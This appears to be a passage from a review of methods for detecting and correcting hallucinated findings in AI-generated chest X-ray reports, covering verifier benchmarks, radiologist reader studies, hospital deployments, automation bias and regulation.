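The table compares three detectors on MIMIC-CXR reports by four generators. The values are AUCs in percent, where 50 is random guessing.

| Generator | *RadFlag* | Semantic entropy | CoEV |
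|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-3B | 56.7 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 55.3 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-Med | 53.1 | 54.9 | 62.0 |

CoEV scores highest of the three for each generator, but none scores far above chance. GREEN, a language model, assigned the labels by comparing the generated text with the reference, so labeling errors may have lowered all the scores.

Rewriting the reports based on CoEV's results raised the F1 score for five common findings on MIMIC-CXR for all four generators tested. InternVL-8B improved the most, from 49.8% to 65.0%. After correction, between 37% and 73% of the findings were still hallucinated, according to the paper's CHAIR measure.

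Results on IU-Xray, a smaller collection, were mixed. The F1 score for LLaVA-Med fell from 22.8% to 12.5%, and the share of Lingshu-7B's sentences containing a hallucination rose from 1.9% to 10.8%. The paper's text reports an average F1 gain of 8.2 points, but the gains in its table average 5.1.

It is also unclear how well CoEV would work on a new patient. Besides using masking to test whether a claim depends on the image, it uses a judgement of whether the claim is factually correct. Zhou, Zou and colleagues do not explain how CoEV obtains this judgement without a reference report. In a test on MIMIC-CXR, the judgement improved F1 more than masking did. F1 was 50.6% with neither check, 54.6% with masking alone, 59.9% with the factual judgement alone and 61.1% with both.

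### Verifiers trained on artificial errors

Training a separate verifier requires examples of false claims. Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, made 27 million of them by altering true findings. If the true finding is edema, the altered versions might negate it, put it in the wrong place or replace it with a lung cyst. They then trained a CLIP-based network to tell real findings from altered ones and to mark where each finding should be.

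The verifier classified 90% to 94% of the findings correctly on four collections, but the data contain many more false findings than real ones. If the test images have the same proportion of false findings as each whole collection, labelling every finding false would be right 92% of the time on MS-CXR, where the trained verifier scored 94%. The verifier's advantage is larger on VinDr-CXR, where it scored 90% and labelling every finding false would score 73%.

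Artificial errors may also be easier to detect than real ones, because replacing edema with a randomly chosen finding often produces an unlikely combination of findings, while a generator with a co-occurrence prior makes plausible mistakes. A fairer test would add findings that usually accompany what the image shows, as LURE's training data does with objects in photographs.

Mahmood and colleagues tested their correction on 439 reports from each of six generators. When the verifier rejected a finding, they deleted the words describing it and asked a language model to turn the rest into a well-formed sentence. The F1 score based on CheXbert labels rose from 0.329 to 0.444 for the generator RGRG and from 0.087 to 0.131 for GPT-4. The improvement of about 40% that the paper highlights is relative and averages this score with two others.

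Two of the published examples show why deletion is risky. In one report, the verifier rejected a left pleural effusion, and the corrected sentence read "an abnormality was found", which is of little use to a doctor.

In the other case, the report ruled out consolidation, edema, effusion and pneumothorax, and the verifier rejected the claim about pneumothorax. The corrected sentence ruled out consolidation, edema, effusion "or other significant abnormalities". If the verifier was right, the patient had a pneumothorax, and the corrected report still implied that there was none.

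*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, uses the verifier only to detect errors. The verifier's error scores have a concordance of 0.997 with scores based on the radiologists' findings, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the published comparison consists of 28 averages, one for each of seven generators on each of four collections, and those averages alone give the same concordance. The verifier can therefore rank generators, but a doctor can't judge from that ranking whether a particular report is right.

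### Missing findings and the choice of judge

The table compares the tests by what checked the claims, what happened to missing findings and who decided whether a claim was true.

| Method | Verifier | Errors tested | Missing findings | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXPoT | separate classifier | real | counted; sometimes added in rewriting | CheXbert labels |
| FactCheXcker | separate image tools | real | counted; not repaired in the main test | radiologists' reports, and measurements by a radiologist on 45 images |
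| CoEV | the generator, with a separate model to find the area | real | counted in F1; not repaired | GREEN and label-based scores |
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2024 | separate network | artificial for detection, real for correction | not repaired | known alterations; similarity to radiologists' reports |
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2025 | separate network | artificial and real | not detected | known alterations; findings in radiologists' reports |
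| *RadFlag* | the generator, with GPT-4 to compare texts | real | not detected | GPT-4 |

*RadFlag* uses GPT-4 both to flag sentences and to label them as true or false, and acknowledges that this could inflate its results. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's labels on 84% of 547 sentences. Radiologists did not compare whole reports before and after correction in any of these tests.

Repairing omissions requires a verifier that checks every image for every finding, including those the report doesn't mention. Heiman and colleagues tried this for breathing tubes. On MedVersa's reports, recall rose from 72% to about 99%, but precision fell to 57%. Correcting only the reports that mentioned a tube had raised precision to 80%. By a rough calculation, checking every image identified about 49 more of the 182 tubes but added about 100 false mentions of tubes.

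All 11 generators ended up with a precision of 57%, the same as that of the classifier used as the verifier. When the verifier's output determines the finding for every image, the generator contributes no evidence about the tube, so the report can only be as accurate as the verifier.

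## Reader studies and clinical deployments

In most proposed uses, a radiologist reads the generated draft beside the image, edits it and signs it. If a set of drafts contains F false findings and radiologists overlook a share m of them, F × m false findings remain in the signed reports. Benchmarks of generators and correctors measure F, but only studies with human readers can measure m. Those studies also have to count findings missing from the draft, which a radiologist can notice only by looking at the image.

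### Radiologists editing generated drafts

Hong and colleagues ran two studies with five radiologists each. In the first, the radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without generated drafts (Health Imaging, *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*). The second used 756 chest X-rays (Radiology Business, *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) report studies of drafts in working hospitals.

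| Study | Radiologists | X-rays | Seconds per report, without → with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong, first study | 5 | 758 | 34.2 → 19.8 | 42% |
| Hong, second study | 5 | 756 | 25.8 → about 19 | about 25% |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | 3 | 50 | 114.3 → 105.4 | 8% |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 | 296 | 147.6 → 120.6 | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 for chest, 15 for other X-rays | 11,980 without, 11,980 with | 189.2 → 159.8 | 16% |

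Drafts saved time on average in every study, but this may be because readers looked less closely at images that seemed normal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI support cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the software found nothing. When there were findings, reading time hardly changed (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). If the software had missed something, the reader would have had to catch it during one of the faster readings.

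The same review reports that radiologists in Hong's first study recognised several findings more often when they had draft reports. For a widened outline of the central chest, recall rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. False findings may also have risen, so higher recall alone does not show that the radiologists read more accurately. The review also reports that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

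Pellegrini and colleagues tested a tool that suggests the next words while a radiologist types. The radiologist can accept them with the Tab key or keep typing. Three radiologists used it and accepted 59% of the suggestions. One wrote 27% faster with the tool and another 9% slower, and the overall time saving could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The average F1 score for findings was 0.37 with the tool and 0.40 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

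The paper highlights an 18% time saving for complex reports, but the researchers defined complexity by how long a report took without the tool. The reports that had taken longest were faster with it, and the others were about 13% slower. Some of this would happen even if the tool had no effect, because a report that took unusually long once will tend to take less time on another occasion.

Pellegrini and colleagues also found that the suggestions depended on the image but that learned language priors could influence them. Typing that a chest drain is in place might therefore prompt a suggestion about a pneumothorax. The tool shows a suggestion only if the model gives it a probability above 50%, but this threshold would not stop a confident error.

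For CT scans, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that editable drafts halved the average reporting time, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. It describes the results as preliminary and leaves diagnostic accuracy and safety to separate evaluation.

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, 36 of them on chest X-rays, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The studies measured outcomes too differently for the reviewers to combine any results. Drafting did not always save time. In a study of brain scans, AI assistance shortened reading from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI-drafted impressions increased editing time.

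### More diagnoses of pneumonia

Bai and colleagues tested a small report generator called Janus-Pro-CXR at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each of the 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. Senior radiologists revised the reports before releasing them.

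Five experienced radiologists rated the juniors' reports on a five-point scale. Reports written with drafts averaged 4.36, and those written without them averaged 4.12. When the raters had to choose between the two, most of them preferred the report written with a draft for 54% of the patients. With 296 patients, this is not clearly more than the 50% expected if the reports were equally good.

The radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients (about 155), and those without drafts in 36.1% (about 107). So in at least 48 patients, the assisted radiologist diagnosed pneumonia and the unassisted one did not. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn uncertain statements into definite ones, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into "bilateral bronchitis". That is an improvement only if the diagnosis is right, and they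 do not report how many of the additional pneumonia diagnoses were correct.

The quality ratings cannot settle this, because the raters used the released reports as their standard, and senior radiologists had produced those reports by revising the juniors' work. If a draft reported a pneumonia that was not there and both the junior and the senior radiologist accepted it, the raters would count the error as correct. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that released reports are an imperfect standard. A panel of radiologists who had seen neither the drafts nor the reports would provide a more independent one.

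### The Northwestern deployment

Huang and colleagues studied the live use of generated draft reports at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. The generator received the new X-ray, an earlier scan, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The earlier scan gave it a basis for words such as "unchanged", which RadTex had learned to write without access to an earlier scan.

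The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using drafts. About four fifths were chest X-rays. Average documentation time fell by 29 seconds, give or take about 22 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use drafts showed no change over the period, so a general increase in speed probably doesn't explain the drop. But the radiologists chose when to use the template containing the draft, and they may have done so more often when the X-ray was easy or the draft looked good.

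Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which came from drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the assisted ones. These results are reassuring about large effects, but they could miss a smaller increase in serious errors:

- With so few corrections, the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them. A correction also requires somebody to notice the error.
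- If serious errors had risen from 5% to 8% of reports, a simple comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would miss the increase more often than it detected it.

The radiologists clearly read the drafts before signing them. Their median edit amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. These figures are hard to reconcile with Becker's Hospital Review's *How Northwestern Medicine spends 100 times less on AI*, which describes AI as completing 95% of a report, though many edits may only change the wording. The article doesn't report how many false findings the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed, so m remains unknown here too.

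Huang and colleagues also used the generated reports to search for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. The search ran in the background without alerting anyone. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. Those reports identified 33 X-rays with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, and the search had flagged 24 of these (73%). With so few cases, the true share could be between about 56% and 85%.

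In all nine missed cases, the generated report stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of the nine pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. The count may leave out some failures, because if a radiologist accepted a draft that wrongly ruled out a pneumothorax, the final report would rule it out too.

### Shortages, delays and human error

Reports written without a generated draft are often late or contain errors too. Huang and colleagues describe a patient who went home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax because the preliminary reading had missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient, hospitalized for suspected pneumonia, had a pneumothorax that was visible on the X-ray, but the care team noticed it only 11 hours later, after the patient's oxygen level dropped. The program had identified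 both cases but was not yet sending alerts.

Radiologists are scarce, especially in low-income countries, where Bai and colleagues cite 1.9 per million people, compared with 97.9 in high-income ones. They estimate that their system would save 90 minutes for a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day. Samir Abboud, who co-wrote the Northwestern study, told Becker's that the main problem is a lack of radiologists rather than accuracy.

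Generated reports can match human ones without being perfect. In one chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, raters found missed findings in 18.5% of assessments of generated reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports. They accepted the generated reports in 70.5% of assessments and the radiologists' reports in 73.3%. When an X-ray would otherwise go unread for many hours, even an imperfect draft could help by moving an urgent case up the queue.

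This argument is strongest for sorting cases and for drafts that a radiologist then checks. Bai and colleagues conclude that their generator can assist radiologists but not replace them. When raters compared its unedited reports with those of unassisted junior radiologists, a majority preferred the generated report for only 30.4% of patients.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises the clearest experiment on it in radiology, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

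| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures do not carry over directly to report drafts, because each suggestion was a single rating and the experimenters chose how often the suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that fluent generated text might strengthen automation bias, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

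The bias may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as AI-generated. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A trainee's draft could therefore mislead a senior radiologist in a similar way.

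The rate at which readers agree with wrong AI suggestions can also overstate the harm those suggestions cause. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in about 120 of the assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these and was correct in 26. But the paper counts only 12 cases as harm from adopting a wrong prediction. In most of the 93, the pathologists would presumably have been wrong without AI too, because the cases were hard for people and AI alike. Over the whole trial, AI assistance made correct diagnoses more likely.

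The results of the two experiments probably differ so much because Dratsch and colleagues planted errors on mammograms that radiologists could usually rate correctly, while the pathology model made its own errors, often on difficult cases. A false report of pneumothorax prompted by a chest drain could resemble a planted error. The lung may be easy to read, in which case a radiologist without the draft would have been right.

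*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a direct test, a pilot study that planted errors in simulated drafts. It reports that drafts saved time without reducing accuracy. Clinically significant errors averaged 0.27 and 0.38 under the two ways of working, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.78. A small pilot with results this variable could miss a sizeable difference in either direction. The paper calls for a large clinical trial with real generated drafts.

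Experience may help radiologists resist errors in text, as it did with mammograms. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated original reports above generated ones, and the gap was larger for senior radiologists than for residents. The paper suggests that senior radiologists may be better at identifying errors. However, the radiologists in this study were rating reports and knew what to look for. A radiologist with a long queue of X-rays has less time to compare each sentence with the image.

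### Proofreading reports without the image

Language models can already find many mistakes in radiologists' reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China (*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, 2026). Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had reviewed them, but 4.6% still contained an error that two experts could identify from the text alone. Examples include a fracture described as on the left in one part of a report and on the right in another, and a measurement given in centimetres instead of millimetres.

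Qwen3, the best of five language models in a preliminary test, detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct. On 300 reports with errors, it found and correctly classified 320 of 335 errors (96%), while three radiologists managed 67%, 53% and 45%. It took about six seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. The model also performed well on 44,839 reports from a second hospital.

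These results do not show that a language model could correct generated reports, because neither the model nor the radiologists saw the images. Wang and colleagues count something as an omission if it appears in the description but not in the conclusion, or the other way round. If a generator adds a pleural effusion that is not in the image and mentions it in both places, the error cannot be found from the text alone. The test is also a poor measure of how well radiologists proofread in practice, when they can look at the image and the patient's history.

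Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check whether a report agrees with its image. The method would still be useful after a radiologist has edited a generated draft. For example, it could flag an effusion that the radiologist deleted from the description but left in the conclusion.

### An automatic corrector before the radiologist

None of the reader studies or deployments above had a program correct the finished draft before a radiologist saw it. Guo and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested CheXPoT prospectively in clinical work. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed systems in which several language models check one another's work, and found that these systems also lacked comprehensive clinical validation. The review calls for randomised trials and for parallel readings of at least 100 consecutive cases.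 It is unclear whether anyone has since run such a trial of a report corrector.

Like CheXPoT, two of the tested generators, Janus-Pro-CXR and RaDialog (the model that Pellegrini and colleagues used), each use a separate classifier. They receive the classifier's findings before writing, but the classifier does not check the draft afterwards, so these studies cannot show what correction would add.

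One might expect that a draft with fewer errors must lead to a better signed report. This holds only if the radiologist remains equally careful. The following numbers are invented:

| 1,000 drafts | False findings in drafts | Share the radiologist overlooks | False findings signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncorrected | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| corrected, same vigilance | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| corrected, lower vigilance | 150 | 30% | 45 |

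In this example, correction reduces false findings in the signed reports as long as the radiologist overlooks less than 27% of those that remain. Whether correction lowers vigilance this much, or at all, has not been tested. One reason to take the possibility seriously is that radiologists in Hong's second study accepted more drafts as the trial went on, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Greater acceptance could reflect growing trust, which would be justified if the drafts were good. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but they had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so their experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed.

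The remaining errors, including any the generator and verifier share, may also be harder to notice, even if the radiologist is just as careful. If the corrector deletes a mention of a real pneumothorax, as CheXPoT sometimes did, the radiologist has one less reason to look for it.

A trial could test this by randomly giving radiologists no draft, an uncorrected draft or a corrected draft, and comparing the signed reports with an independent reading of the images. It would need enough X-rays on which the corrector is known to be wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a small version of this design. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI software, at least four weeks apart, and in half of the scans the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

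### Regulation and professional guidance

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,400 authorised medical devices that use AI by the end of 2025, and that radiology was the largest specialty. The total does not show how many of these devices, if any, write complete reports. Authorisation applies to a device's intended use, so a hospital can't assume that permission for a program that detects pneumothorax extends to one that drafts the whole report. KARA-CXR, the generator in Hong's second study, was for research only. Huang and colleagues describe further evaluation of their pneumothorax alerts as groundwork for regulatory approval.

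The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models that, according to Elnaeem, warns against automation bias and against delegating clinical judgement to AI without supervision. Huang, Zhu and Ni report that recent radiology guidance on generative AI similarly calls for human oversight, testing at each hospital before use and monitoring afterwards.

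Under professional rules in the United States, the interpreting physician signs the final report of an ultrasound examination, while rules in the United Kingdom allow some qualified sonographers to sign it themselves. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine requires documentation of any significant discrepancy between the preliminary and final reports. Elnaeem finds no framework that transfers responsibility for a report to software. A radiologist who signs a corrected draft would therefore be responsible both for false findings the corrector left in and for real ones it removed.
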